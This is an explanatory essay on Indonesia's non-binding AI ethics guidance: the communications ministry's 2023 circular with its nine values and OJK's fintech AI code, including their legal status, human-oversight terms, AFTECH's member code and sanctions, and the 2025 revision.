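# Indonesia's non-binding AI ethics rules: the 2023 ministerial circular and the fintech code

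## Where the two documents came from and why neither is law

Indonesia has no statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Two authorities issued its main official guidance on AI ethics in the last weeks of 2023, within about a month of each other. The communications ministry issued Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on the ethics of artificial intelligence (the circular), which contains nine ethical values for businesses that do AI-based programming and for the public bodies and private companies that run online services. The financial regulator and four industry associations launched a guide to a code of ethics for responsible and trustworthy AI in financial technology (the fintech code), which rests on five principles. Both documents are soft law, meaning official guidance that carries no sanction of its own. The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners (2024) told its clients that both were part of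 a soft-law approach it also saw in other countries.

The ministry was then the Ministry of Communication and Informatics (Kominfo) and is now the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi). Budi Arie Setiadi was its minister in 2023, and his deputy, Nezar Patria, did much of the public explaining of the circular. The financial regulator is the independent Financial Services Authority (Otoritas Jasa Keuangan, or OJK), which has a narrower field than the ministry. It licenses peer-to-peer lenders, for example, of which Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) counts 96, while the central bank, Bank Indonesia, supervises payment firms.

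The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2020–2045 came before both documents. Nandini describes it as a first step towards a strategy for developing AI in the country in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, a set of written answers from the ministry's legal bureau to a university student.

### From announcement to signature

Nezar announced the circular on Wednesday 30 August 2023, at a forum on personal data protection in Badung, Bali, where he spoke about the mass collection of data from the internet. *Ministry drafting AI use guidelines to protect personal data* (Rochman and Adji, 2023) reports his warning that companies scraping the web to train AI still had to comply with existing rules, including copyright and respect for personal data. He also cited a joint statement in which 12 data protection authorities, including those of the United Kingdom and Australia,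 reminded social media platforms to protect their users' information from unlawful scraping. The circular therefore began as something close to a supplement to data protection law and only later became a general statement on AI ethics.

Consultation ran through the autumn. In mid-November the ministry was still taking comments from civil society, industry and universities, as one of its officials, Hario Bismo Kuntaro, told Isaac (2023), and it aimed to finish by December. It held a focus group on the draft on 27 November. Kominfo Next's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an issue of the ministry's magazine devoted to AI, describes the foreign material that officials had studied. Their main reference was UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states had adopted. Nezar also pointed to Singapore's voluntary governance framework, China's new and binding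 rules on generative AI, and the European Union's AI Act, which was still being negotiated but would be binding once passed.

The draft circulating at the time was narrower than the final text. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, it addressed only businesses registered under KBLI 62015, the official classification code for AI-based programming, and listed six values: inclusivity, humanity, security, democracy, transparency, and credibility and accountability. The final version lists nine values, but democracy is not among them. The draft also gave companies broad responsibilities, such as protecting the public where AI uses personal data, preparing a risk management strategy, and ensuring that AI "does not replace human existence". It had no sanctions, and in two press releases on 5 and 6 December the ministry defended this by saying that the document was a normative guideline, not a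 statutory provision.

Nezar also told reporters on 5 December that the circular was soft regulation, "just an ethical reference" (Alfarizi and Febriati, 2023, *Indonesia to Issue Circular on AI Code of Ethics This Month*). His minister, Budi, seemed less settled on 13 December, when he said that the guideline might be either a circular letter or a ministerial regulation. "Depends on the need," he said, adding that it was "just a starter" (Maharso and Alfarizi, 2023, *Kominfo Ministry to Launch Ethical Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*). He may have been speaking loosely, because the ministry had been announcing a circular since August. But the two forms have very different legal effects, and a ministerial regulation could have been binding.

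Six days later, on Tuesday 19 December 2023, he signed a circular, and the public launch followed on Friday 22 December at the ministry's offices in Jakarta. Accounts give different dates because some refer to the signing and others to the launch. VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023) reports that Budi gave the date as the 19th when he spoke at the launch, and said that the circular was now in effect. The state news agency ANTARA (2023) also gives the 19th as the date of official release and describes the document as a first step.

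At the same press conference, the minister said that the circular was not legally binding and that his staff were drafting a regulation that would be, according to VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*. InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* reports that he also described the circular as a bridge to a more comprehensive AI law. Critics who call the circular non-binding are therefore pointing out something the ministry had already acknowledged.

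### The launch of the fintech code

OJK finished first, launching the fintech code at the Indonesia Fintech Summit in November 2023 with the associations for fintech firms in general (AFTECH), Islamic fintech (AFSI), online lending (AFPI) and crowdfunding (ALUDI). Hasan Fawzi, the OJK executive in charge of technology innovation and digital assets, said the aim was to reduce the risks of using AI in the industry.

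Some sources date the launch to 23 November, while the lawyers Fitrianggraeni, Purnama and Ralf give the 24th. The 23rd is more likely. Tempo's *OJK Launches Ethical Guidelines to Artificial Intelligence Use in Fintech Industry*, published on 24 November, reports that Hasan spoke in Jakarta "today", but this looks like the date of a press statement issued the day after the launch. A writer relying on that report would date the launch to the 24th.

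The text that firms consult is later than either date. Fitrianggraeni and her co-authors used the version on OJK's website, dated 6 December 2023, about two weeks after the launch. This explains why some lists, including the law firm Morrison Foerster's, date the fintech code to December. OJK revised the guidance in 2025, mainly to account for generative AI (ANTARA, 2025).

### What a circular letter is in Indonesian law

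Whether an official document binds the public in Indonesia depends first on its form. The governing statute is Law 12 of 2011 on the making of legislation, in Indonesian *UU No 12 2011*. Its Article 7 contains a ranked list, the hierarchy of legislation:

1. the 1945 Constitution;
2. decrees of the People's Consultative Assembly;
3. statutes passed by parliament, and emergency government regulations that stand in for statutes;
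4. government regulations;
5. presidential regulations;
6. provincial regulations;
7. regulations of regencies and cities.

Legal force follows rank, so a presidential regulation gives way to a statute. Circular letters do not appear anywhere in the list.

Their absence from the list does not prove that they are non-binding, because ministerial regulations are also missing from it and can bind. Article 8 of the same law recognises types of legislation outside the seven ranks, including regulations made by ministers, Bank Indonesia and other state bodies. A circular signed by a minister could fall under this article only if it met the definition of legislation. *Jenis, Hirarki, Fungsi, dan Materi PUU* (Widyastuti, 2021), training material for the Constitutional Court's education centre, gives the standard definition: a written rule that contains generally binding legal norms and that an authorised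 body has made through the procedure laid down for legislation. The AI circular does not meet this definition. It is written and comes from a minister, but it creates no generally binding norm, as the minister himself confirmed, and it did not go through that procedure.

The rules for circulars come from a National Archives (ANRI) regulation on official correspondence, *Pedoman Umum Tata Naskah Dinas* (Regulation 5 of 2021). Article 10 defines a circular letter as an official document that gives notice of a particular matter considered important and urgent. The head of the institution or an official delegated by the head issues it.

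Nandini, who drafts legislation for the ministry, cites the archives regulation but paraphrases it loosely. She describes a circular as an official document that passes on instructions or guidance from an institution's leadership. That wording is closer to Article 8, which covers a separate type of document, the instruction (*instruksi*), used to give orders on carrying out a policy already contained in legislation. Her reading has some basis, because the regulation does class circulars as directive documents. But Article 6 lists legislation, instructions, circulars and standard operating procedures as four separate types of directive document, so under the regulation a circular is not a kind of legislation.

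The archives regulation guides official communication by state institutions and regional governments. It also applies, with the necessary changes, to state universities, state-owned enterprises, political organisations and civil society organisations, but it does not list private companies. A minister can still send them a circular under the regulation, but Article 10 does not make the circular binding on a company that receives it. A software firm breaks no law merely by ignoring the AI circular, although its conduct may break some other law.

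*UU No 12 2011* does not recognise circulars as legislation, yet Bank Indonesia has used them to set rules for the banking industry, as the legal study *Analisis Yuridis Keberadaan Peraturan Bersama Menteri dalam Sistem Peraturan* points out. Companies therefore have some reason to take a circular from a powerful authority more seriously than its formal status requires. Kominfo officials, however, said repeatedly that the ministry's 2023 AI circular was guidance.

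### Why the ministry chose this form

Nandini's answers are the fullest official explanation of the choice. They are undated but discuss events of 2025, so they come at least a year and a half after the signature and partly defend a decision already made. She writes that the ministry wanted a quick, adaptable instrument while it prepared a ministerial regulation or something higher. Circulars are not part of the hierarchy of legislation, so the minister could issue one as a tactical step without the longer procedure that binding rules require. No rules on AI existed, and a circular could fill the gap in the meantime. She calls such soft law a "regulatory shock absorber", a way of responding to technology that moves faster than the legislative cycle.

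She also acknowledges that a circular has limited normative force because it contains no sanctions and falls outside the hierarchy of laws. It can serve as a temporary guide that brings behaviour into line, but it does not replace binding legislation. The minister could act quickly because he was not making law, which is also why the circular's force is limited.

These reasons were at least not invented after the fact. In November 2023 Nezar was already describing the circular as an ethical framework to precede more comprehensive regulation, and he told the focus group that Indonesia needed to start thinking about legally binding rules to protect users and the wider public. The ministry also did move quickly, going from announcement to signature in under four months.

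The legal gap was a lack of rules written specifically for AI, and companies using AI were still subject to existing law. Nezar acknowledged in the same period that existing law could still accommodate uses of AI, and named the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law) and the government regulation on electronic systems. He doubted whether those rules were an adequate response to the disruption AI was causing.

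Some of Nandini's other arguments fit this case poorly. She says circulars keep an organisation internally aligned and give operational direction. Those are advantages when a minister writes to civil servants, who have to follow their superiors, but they matter much less when the readers are private developers.

The case for the circular as a stopgap has also weakened over time. A temporary measure is easiest to defend when its replacement is close, but Morrison Foerster still listed the circular as the country's interim framework in 2026. Two presidential regulations, one of them on AI ethics, were in preparation when Nandini wrote.

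### How the fintech code differs in form

The fintech code is a guide, not a circular letter or an OJK regulation. *Fintech 2025* (Nurmansyah, Devina and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a reference from which the industry associations are to write their own codes of conduct. OJK does make binding rules. One set, also explained in *Fintech 2025*, requires every peer-to-peer lending company to hold at least 12.5 billion rupiah in equity by 4 July 2025, and a supervisor can check the accounts.

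This gives OJK's guide a second stage that the circular lacks. Kominfo hoped that companies would use its circular to write their internal policies on data and AI ethics, which leaves each company to set its own rules and judge its own compliance. OJK put the industry associations between itself and the companies. An association can make its code a binding condition of membership, even though OJK's guide binds nobody.

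AFTECH's later general code for the industry, *Kode Etik Penyelenggaran Teknologi Finansial di Sektor Jasa Keuangan yang Bertanggung Jawab*, defines itself as a set of jointly agreed, voluntary and binding principles, processes and guidance for the association's members. It can be both voluntary and binding because a firm accepts the obligation by joining. Since that obligation comes from membership and not from the state, the code applies only to AFTECH's members, and its force depends on the association's willingness to discipline them.

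## The ministry's circular: whom it addresses and what it asks

The circular has three parts: ethical values, ways of putting them into practice, and responsibilities. *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry* (Susanto, 2023) reported this division when the ministry launched the document. InfoKomputer printed the provisions in Indonesian, with some typing errors. Two law firms summarised them in English: Assegaf Hamzah & Partners in *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and HBT in *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*. The three versions agree closely, except for a one-word difference that greatly changes the meaning of a clause about automated decisions.

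### The three groups

The circular most obviously addresses AI programming firms registered under business classification code KBLI 62015, since they build AI systems or advise on them. It also covers public and private electronic system operators, meaning any public body or company that runs an online or electronic service, such as a city government with an online permit service or a company with a shopping app. The 2025 edition of the classification renumbers KBLI 62015 as 62194, so the code cited in the circular is now out of date.

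Adding the operators to the draft's KBLI 62015 firms widened the audience greatly, though exactly how far is less clear. HBT reads the circular as covering operators that themselves engage in AI-based programming. Budi also tied the operators to that activity at the launch, as quoted in ANTARA's *Kemenkominfo luncurkan pedoman etika AI*. On this reading, a hospital that buys a finished diagnostic tool and does no programming falls outside the circular. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) describes the circular as general guidance for businesses "when utilising AI-based programs", which would include the hospital.

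The circular's terms favour the wider reading. According to HBT, the "implementation" of AI (*penyelenggaraan*) that it covers includes research, product development, marketing and use. On this reading, the circular covers a hospital that uses AI even if its staff write no code. Still, a company that doesn't want to be covered could argue that it isn't.

Some readers have misunderstood whom the circular addresses. The university student whose questions Nandini answered thought it was about AI in higher education, and she had to point out that its title mentions only the ethics of artificial intelligence. A university would come under the circular as an operator of electronic systems, like any other institution with online services.

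According to Djawanews' *Resmi Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan*, Budi also said that the circular would apply throughout Indonesia, including to foreign platforms operating there, such as Meta and Google. This is consistent with the category of private operator, which depends on running a service and not on nationality. But the circular is no more binding on foreign companies than on Indonesian ones, which it does not bind. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners writes that a circular is not binding on anyone except its specific addressees, which could suggest that this one does bind the three groups it addresses, but Budi had ruled that out at the launch.

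### The definition of AI

In HBT's translation, the circular defines AI as computer programming that carries out "precise data processing" or data analysis. The ministry (Kemenkominfo) reused this definition from its *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika Nomor 3 Tahun 2021* (2021), a regulation on business licensing issued more than two years earlier.

Taken literally, the definition covers a payroll program, which is a form of programming and processes data precisely. It does not mention learning, inference or autonomy, which usually distinguish AI from ordinary software. HBT considers it broader than the definitions used in the European Union, Australia and Singapore. However, the word "precise" (*cermat*) might exclude a chatbot that invents court cases, since it is not processing data precisely, though the ministry can hardly have intended that.

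The circular lists machine learning, natural language processing, expert systems, deep learning, robotics and neural networks as AI techniques. The 2021 regulation named only the first three. Both lists end by mentioning other subsets of AI, so neither is exhaustive.

Such a definition would be a serious defect in a law with penalties, because a software company could not tell whether the law applied to it. It does less damage in voluntary guidance, since the payroll company can ignore the circular without penalty. It would become a problem if officials copied it again, into a binding AI regulation.

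### The nine values

The nine values, in the circular's order, are inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, personal data protection, sustainable development and environment, and intellectual property. The circular explains each in only a sentence or two. HBT finds them broadly similar to other jurisdictions' principles, but thinks Singapore's are more focused and practical. That criticism is fair if a company cannot tell from the wording what to do, or if an outsider cannot check whether the company has done it.

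Under the circular, inclusivity means paying attention to equality, justice and peace when producing information and innovation for the common good. It would be very hard to show that a firm had failed to pay attention to peace. A lender might respond to the clause by testing whether its software treats ethnic or religious groups differently, but the clause does not call for a test.

Under the value of humanity, companies should protect human rights, social relations, and people's beliefs, opinions and thoughts. A social media platform could apply this by not profiling its users by religion or politics. Human rights are defined in law, but protecting social relations could mean many different things. An outsider could check whether the platform kept a specific promise, but not whether it complied with the value as a whole.

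The circular's guidance on security is more practical. It asks companies to keep users and data secure, protect privacy, and put users' rights first so that nobody is harmed. In practice, this calls for ordinary information security measures, such as access controls, encryption and a plan for data breaches. An auditor could check all of these, but would need a technical standard from elsewhere because the circular does not contain one.

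Accessibility means that AI should be inclusive and non-discriminatory, and that every user has the same right of access to AI-based technology. An investigator could check whether an app turns away certain customers or is unusable for blind people. But read literally, an equal right of access would also rule out paid tiers and age limits. The ministry presumably did not intend that, so a company has to guess which differences in treatment the principle rules out.

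Under the transparency clause, AI should be based on transparency about the data used, to prevent misuse. Businesses and operators "can" give entitled users access to information about how developers handle data. The Indonesian verb, *dapat*, permits disclosure without requiring it. The clause does not specify which users are entitled.

Djawanews reports that Nezar gave a plainer example, saying a company could declare that a product is generative AI. Anyone can check for such a label by looking at the product, so his example is easier to test than anything in the clause. But the clause concerns data, and the circular's explanation of transparency includes no duty to label products. Since 8 June 2026, a regulation on electronic commerce has required businesses to tell consumers when they use AI to generate, display, recommend or promote goods and services, according to Morrison Foerster.

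The wording on credibility and accountability is firmer. Information produced with AI *must* be trustworthy, and someone must be able to answer for it when it reaches the public. A news site could comply by having an editor check AI-written articles and naming the person responsible. The circular does not specify who should answer for an error, how quickly a company should correct it, or how many errors are acceptable. On a strict reading, a single false answer from a public chatbot would not meet the requirement that information be trustworthy.

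Personal data protection is the easiest value to put into practice, because companies must protect data in line with existing legislation. The Personal Data Protection Law (PDP Law) sets out the duties, and an outsider can check whether a company meets them. The value therefore adds nothing to what companies already had to do.

"Sustainable development and environment" means carefully considering the effects of AI on people, the environment and other living things. A data centre company could estimate how much electricity and water its models use, and an outsider could ask for the figures. But a company can consider an effect without writing anything down or changing its plans.

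On intellectual property, as on data protection, the circular refers companies to existing legislation, but here the legislation has gaps. In January 2024, Assegaf Hamzah & Partners identified a lack of clear rules on the use of other people's works as training data and on the authorship and ownership of what an AI system generates. The firm called on the Ministry of Law and Human Rights to issue concrete guidance. A developer could not learn from the circular, for example, whether it was allowed to train a model on a newspaper's archive.

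Rianthi and Kurniawan (2025), in *Problems of Legal Certainty in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the circular's unclear provisions as a problem for businesses that use AI. In the ministry's defence, principles for every sector have to be general, because a bank and a games studio need different rules on, say, accessibility. This defence holds only if each company then writes its own rules, so the internal policy matters more than the values themselves.

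### The internal policy and the responsibilities

The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners identifies only one key requirement in the circular, which is that businesses and operators that do AI programming must develop and implement internal guidelines on AI ethics. "Must" is the firm's word, and it is stronger than the ministry's description of the circular as guidance. The closest clause in InfoKomputer's copy is looser, saying that AI activities should be based on the ethics and codes of ethics that apply to businesses and operators.

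In HBT's account, by contrast, KBLI 62015 firms already had to have an internal policy on data and AI ethics, and the circular gives them guidance on what to put in it. Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar purpose for the draft. The difference between the two accounts matters little to an AI developer, which has to write a policy either way, but it does matter to a public body or an online shop. If the circular only helps firms that already have to have a policy, a shop without one has no particular reason to write it.

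Under the rest of the section on practice, developers should run public education programmes covering technical skills as well as ethical and social questions. AI programming should support human activity, and people should use AI to become more creative at solving problems. The government, operators and users should all supervise AI and prevent unlawful uses of it. The clause describes no procedure and does not divide the work between them, so each could reasonably leave it to the others.

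The circular then lists seven responsibilities. Some are very broad, such as preventing racism and every kind of action that harms people, or using AI to improve innovation. Others are closer to something a company could document. Developers should provide information about the technology they are developing in order to prevent harm. The clause mentions users, the ministry and the public, but its grammar leaves unclear whether they should receive the information or be protected by it. Companies should also pay attention to risk management and crisis management. The draft's risk management strategy was more definite, because an inspector could have asked to see it.

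The responsibility with the largest consequences concerns automated decisions. In InfoKomputer's copy, companies must ensure that AI does not determine policy or make decisions "concerning humanity" (*yang menyangkut kemanusiaan*). Both law firms give a narrower version, which says AI must not be the *sole* determinant. Suppose a lender's software scores loan applicants and a clerk approves whatever it recommends. The clerk's approval may be enough to comply if the word "sole" belongs in the text. If it doesn't, the lender has a problem, because the software is in effect making the decisions.

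The law firms' version is probably right, because the firms agree with each other and InfoKomputer's copy contains enough slips elsewhere that a missing word would not be surprising. A complete ban on AI decisions would also be odd in a document that encourages companies to use AI to solve problems. But the narrower version is much easier to satisfy, and it includes no test of whether the human involved has the time, information or authority to disagree with the software.

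The translators also differ on which decisions the clause covers. HBT uses the literal "humanity", while Assegaf Hamzah & Partners refers to decisions involving "human livelihood". Refusing a loan or dismissing a worker affects someone's livelihood, but under HBT's wording a company could argue that neither decision is about humanity and that the clause is for graver matters. The Indonesian word allows both readings, and the circular gives no examples.

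### The internal policy as a condition of doing business

For KBLI 62015 firms, the internal policy was a legal duty before the circular existed. Kemenkominfo's Regulation 3 of 2021, signed and in force on 1 April of that year, sets standards for businesses in post, telecommunications and electronic systems, and one of them is for AI-based programming. It is a ministerial regulation that implements a government regulation on risk-based business licensing, a system in which the checks on a business depend on how risky the activity is. Under the AI standard, a firm had to:

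- write and apply an internal policy on data and AI ethics;
- employ at least one expert who met the national competence standard for AI, in the subfield of data science;
- publicise its innovations through events, demonstrations or other means open to the public, with due regard for privacy;
- report on its business to the ministry every year, by 30 April of the following year.

There were organisational demands too, including a director, heads of finance, development and sales, and at least an instant-messaging channel for the community.

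The checks were light. The ministry classed AI programming as a medium-low risk, so a firm showed compliance by self-declaration. The firm declared that it was *willing* to write and apply an ethics policy, but the standard did not require the firm to submit it. Officials could evaluate the annual reports, follow up complaints and inspect a sample of firms. The AI standard contains no sanction for a firm that fails to do what it declared, so any penalty would have to come from other legislation.

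The binding 2021 standard also did not specify what the required policy should contain. The circular suggests contents, but only as advice. A firm could have met its duty under the regulation with a policy that left out most of the nine values, as long as it dealt with data and AI ethics in some way.

Meutya Viada Hafid, the minister of the renamed ministry, signed a replacement for the 2021 regulation on 20 October 2025. Article 7 of the new regulation, Komdigi's *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Digital Nomor 15 Tahun 2025* (2025), repeals the older one, and an annex now contains the standards for each line of business. Licences that the ministry had already issued stay valid until they expire, while new and pending applications follow the 2025 rules. A new AI firm therefore has to look to the annex for any duty to have an ethics policy. The earlier standard already included the competence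 requirement and the annual report.

The eight articles of the 2025 regulation contain no sanctions either. Article 5 makes the minister responsible for supervision, which must follow existing legislation.

Licensing standards of this kind leave out most of the circular's audience. They apply to businesses by registration code, so a standard for AI programming does not cover a bank or an online shop registered under another code, even if it runs AI systems. The 2021 version covered only Indonesian legal entities, which excluded a foreign platform unless it had set up a local company and registered it for this work. Public bodies are also excluded, because they do not need a business licence. The circular would address a government agency that used AI to sort applications for social assistance, but the licensing standard would not require that agency to have an ethics policy.

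## The fintech code: what it asks of financial technology firms

The fintech code has a narrower audience than the circular. OJK wrote it for financial technology firms and launched it in late 2023 with four associations, whose English names Fitrianggraeni and colleagues give:

- AFTECH, the Indonesian Fintech Association, is the general body. The businesses it covers include comparison sites, credit scorers, financial planners, payment firms and online lenders.
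- AFSI, the Indonesian Sharia Fintech Association, represents firms that offer financial services under Islamic law.
- AFPI, the Indonesian Joint Funding Fintech Association, represents online lenders, which match borrowers with people or institutions willing to fund their loans.
- ALUDI, the Indonesian Crowdfunding Services Association, represents platforms on which businesses raise money from many small investors.

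The guide cites two foreign models. One is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which governments first adopted in 2019. Most of the guide's principles have a close counterpart among the OECD's. The other is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary method for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of an organisation's own AI systems. It lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, as do parts of the guide.

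### The five principles

The first principle is that AI should be based on Pancasila, the Indonesian state philosophy of belief in one God, a just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy through deliberation, and social justice. This is the only principle with no foreign counterpart, and the hardest to test. Almost any lender could argue that its software serves social justice by giving more people access to credit, and a critic could cite the interest rates to argue the opposite.

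The second principle, that AI should be beneficial, has a similar weakness. A faster credit decision benefits the lender and usually the borrower, but a system that is very good at finding people who will accept expensive loans may benefit only the lender.

The other three principles contain more that an auditor could check. Under the principle that AI should be fair and accountable, a firm needs unbiased and current data. A lender that trained its scoring model on ten-year-old loans, most of them to men in Java, would fall short on both counts. An auditor could fairly easily establish whether data is current, but bias is harder to assess because there are several ways to measure it and they can conflict. A model that approves men and women at the same rate may still make more mistakes about one group than the other, and the word "unbiased" does not specify which measure to use.

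The firm also needs a framework for its liability to consumers that sets out in advance who will answer for an error and how. An auditor could ask to see this framework, but its existence would not prove that the firm treats harmed customers well, since a firm could write one under which it accepts very little liability.

The fourth principle is that AI should be transparent and explicable. Firms should explain their systems in plain language, which rules out giving customers a page of statistics. A firm may rely on its vendor's explanation, which is realistic because many small fintech firms buy their software and could not explain how it works themselves. But a vendor can usually explain only how its product works in general, while an applicant who is refused wants to know why. A vendor also has a commercial interest in keeping its method secret.

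The fifth principle, that AI should be robust and secure, calls for regular testing and the ability to recover from errors. These are ordinary engineering practices that leave records, such as test reports and failure logs. But each firm sets its own parameters for robustness. One payment firm might accept a fraud detector that wrongly blocks one transaction in a hundred, while a competitor accepts only one in ten thousand. Both could pass their own tests, so an outsider could confirm that each firm tests its system but could not conclude that the two systems are equally reliable.

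Some freedom of this kind is reasonable. An error in a budgeting app does less harm than an error in a loan decision, so a single error rate would not suit both. OJK could have kept this flexibility but asked firms to justify or publish their parameters, which would have let outsiders compare them.

### "Ensure" and "endeavour"

Under the guide, firms should "ensure" (*memastikan*) some results and "endeavour" (*mengupayakan*) to reach others. Indonesian lawyers know this distinction from the country's contract law, inherited from the Dutch, under which a person may owe either a result or only a proper effort.

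The choice of verb determines what counts as failure. A lender that must "ensure" its data is current fails as soon as the data is out of date, however hard it tried, but one that must only "endeavour" to keep the data current can defend itself by showing that it had a reasonable process for updating it. A consumer would find failure much harder to prove under the second standard, because the firm holds the evidence of its efforts.

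The difference has little practical effect in the guide itself, because OJK attached no sanction to either kind of duty. It matters more when an association turns the guide into rules for its members. An association that copied the weaker verb would have trouble disciplining a member that had made some attempt to comply.

### Human-on-the-loop

The guide calls human supervision "human-on-the-loop", though some English summaries use "human in the loop", which is a different arrangement. *OJK Ingatkan Risiko Penggunaan AI dalam Proses Underwriting dan Klaim Asuransi* (Jumar, 2026) reports that Sumarjono, who heads insurance supervision at OJK, explained both terms to insurers in November 2026. He said that a human in the loop approves each important decision, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. He added a third arrangement, "human-in-command", in which people set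 the purposes and limits of the AI.

At a lender that receives 10,000 applications a day, a human in the loop would have to approve the software's important recommendations before they took effect. With a human on the loop, the software could accept and refuse applicants by itself while an employee watched the approval rates and stopped the system if something looked wrong. The summaries that say "in the loop" therefore overstate how strict the guide is.

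The looser arrangement has a practical justification, since small loans could become unprofitable if a person had to review every application. But someone watching totals will probably miss a mistake about one person, which may be serious for that person.

The looser arrangement could also conflict with the ministry's circular, which covers online lenders as operators of electronic systems. According to the law firms' version of the circular, AI must not be the sole determinant of decisions concerning humanity. If that includes loan decisions, a lender could follow OJK's guide and still depart from the circular whenever its software refused an applicant and no employee intervened. Neither document is binding, so the lender would face no penalty for following the easier one.

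OJK's advice for insurance is now stricter, and is close to having a human in the loop. According to Jumar, Sumarjono said that AI could analyse data and recommend whom to insure and which claims to pay, but that the final decision still needed human judgement.

### From the guide to the associations' codes

The associations that were to turn OJK's guide into codes of conduct had written such codes before. Nurmansyah and colleagues report that AFPI has a code of conduct for all peer-to-peer lenders, and that in November 2020 AFTECH issued codes for aggregators, credit scorers and financial planners. According to Chambers, AFTECH and AFPI are the two associations that OJK recognises, and their codes are an attempt to supervise matters that regulation does not yet cover.

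AFTECH has since done the same for AI by including a clause on it in its *Kode Etik Penyelenggara Teknologi Finansial di Sektor Jasa Keuangan yang Bertanggung Jawab*, which took effect on 5 December 2025, two years after the guide. It is less clear whether AFPI, AFSI and ALUDI have adopted anything similar.

The code's opening list of laws and regulations includes the ministry's circular but not OJK's guide. A code that binds AFTECH's members is therefore based partly on the ministry's advice, although the ministry never planned this. OJK's guide still influenced the code's content. The AI clause, for example, requires that innovation rest on the values of Pancasila and that firms have a framework for accountability.

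AFTECH defines AI much better than the circular does. Its definition covers systems that work fully or partly autonomously and turn inputs into predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. The definition closely follows the OECD's wording and would exclude an ordinary payroll program.

The clause then applies the code's ten general principles to AI. Its more specific demands are that:

- AI does not discriminate by race, gender, religion or other characteristics;
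- AI does not replace people in important decisions, for which the firm adopts the principle of "Human in the Loop";
- the firm has frameworks for reducing risk and for taking responsibility;
- AI does not make decisions without human supervision;
- the firm evaluates whether its AI complies with the code and reports the result to AFTECH.

AFTECH has gone further than OJK's guide on human supervision by choosing the stricter term, but it does not define that term or say which decisions count as important. An employee who only monitors the system would satisfy the separate ban on decisions without supervision. A lender that wanted to automate its small loans could argue that decisions on these loans are not important and that monitoring is enough.

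The duty to report to AFTECH is the most useful addition because it creates a record outside the firm. But the clause sets no deadline, format or minimum content for the report, and the firm evaluates itself. The law firm ABNR presented the code on the day it took effect. Its slides, *Kode Etik AFTECH yang Terintegrasi* (2025), list the ten AI principles but don't mention the report.

The AI clause also uses weaker verbs than the rest of the code. AFTECH repeatedly uses "obliged" (*wajib*) in its rules on personal data, but never in the AI clause. A few of the AI demands use "must" (*harus*), including the one for a risk framework. But firms "need to" ensure (*perlu memastikan*) that their AI is honest and fair, and they "can" (*dapat*) consider the interests of vulnerable groups. An ethics council would therefore have very little basis for punishing a firm that ignored those groups.

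Other parts of the code have stronger rules on bias, but these rules conflict. The chapter on innovation requires firms to assess their products regularly to keep bias minimal, while the chapter on cyber security prohibits any bias in members' algorithms. No lender could meet the second standard if bias included every small statistical difference between groups, so AFTECH will presumably apply the first.

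### What AFTECH can do to a member

AFTECH's ethics council supervises members and decides on penalties. Under the code it can:

1. issue a written warning;
2. report the member's name and the breach to OJK or the central bank;
3. suspend the member for up to six months, with the option of an extension;
4. expel the member permanently;
5. recommend that the regulator revoke the member's licence.

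The council may also impose other penalties that the association's statutes allow, and it does not have to apply the listed penalties in order. It chooses a penalty based on how often the firm has broken the code, how much harm this caused, whether the firm acted deliberately, and other factors such as the size of the business. It can expel a member for deliberate or repeated failure to report to the association, so a firm that persistently refused to submit its AI evaluation would risk its membership.

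These powers are considerable for a private association, and the ministry has no similar powers under its circular. The most severe depend on OJK, because AFTECH can only recommend that a firm lose its licence. OJK would need grounds in its own regulations, and a breach of an association's code may not provide them. Firms may worry more about being reported to OJK than about suspension, because a report could lead OJK to examine the rest of their business.

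The council seems unlikely to use its powers often. Under the code, a firm that breaks the rules *may* face sanctions. The council may suggest yearly tests of ethics and cyber security and then mark members green, yellow or red, but it is not required to do either. Associations also depend on their members' goodwill, which makes it awkward to expel a large member. Information from members is confidential in most circumstances, and the code does not require the council to publish its decisions, so a customer choosing between two lenders may be unable to find out that one is marked red.

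AFTECH built a regulatory compliance system with the legal information company Hukumonline. The association's newsletter, *Fintech Update* (2025), presents the system as a practical way to encourage firms to follow AFTECH's code. The newsletter came out in August 2025, before the AI clause took effect.

### The 2025 update

OJK launched a revised guide in Bali on 1 December 2025, at a digital finance conference it held with the OECD. Hasan Fawzi, the OJK executive who had launched the original, said that recent developments required a quick response. According to ANTARA (2025), the revision takes account of generative AI, whose risks include invented answers, leaks of personal data, and bias that distorts risk decisions. It also strengthens the guidance on consumer protection, the reliability of models and data, financial inclusion, data protection and cyber resilience.

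According to the report, OJK added fairness as a basic principle, and there are now six. The 2023 guide already included fairness, but as part of a single principle, "fair and accountable". The revised list separates this into "fair and just" and "accountable", which makes sense because a firm can take full responsibility for a system that treats people unfairly.

Hasan said the OECD had reviewed and supported the changes. Indonesia is applying to join the organisation, and OJK (2025) describes the conference as part of that process. The application gives OJK a reason to keep its guidance close to OECD standards, regardless of domestic criticism.

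The revision may cover fewer firms than the original. OJK describes it as a guide for financial technology "under the supervision of IAKD", the OJK department for technology innovation, digital assets and crypto assets. A different department supervises peer-to-peer lenders. If the phrase limits the guide's scope, the updated version excludes these lenders, even though they make some of the most consequential automated decisions in the industry and their association helped to launch the original. A lender that belongs to AFTECH would still be subject to AFTECH's code.

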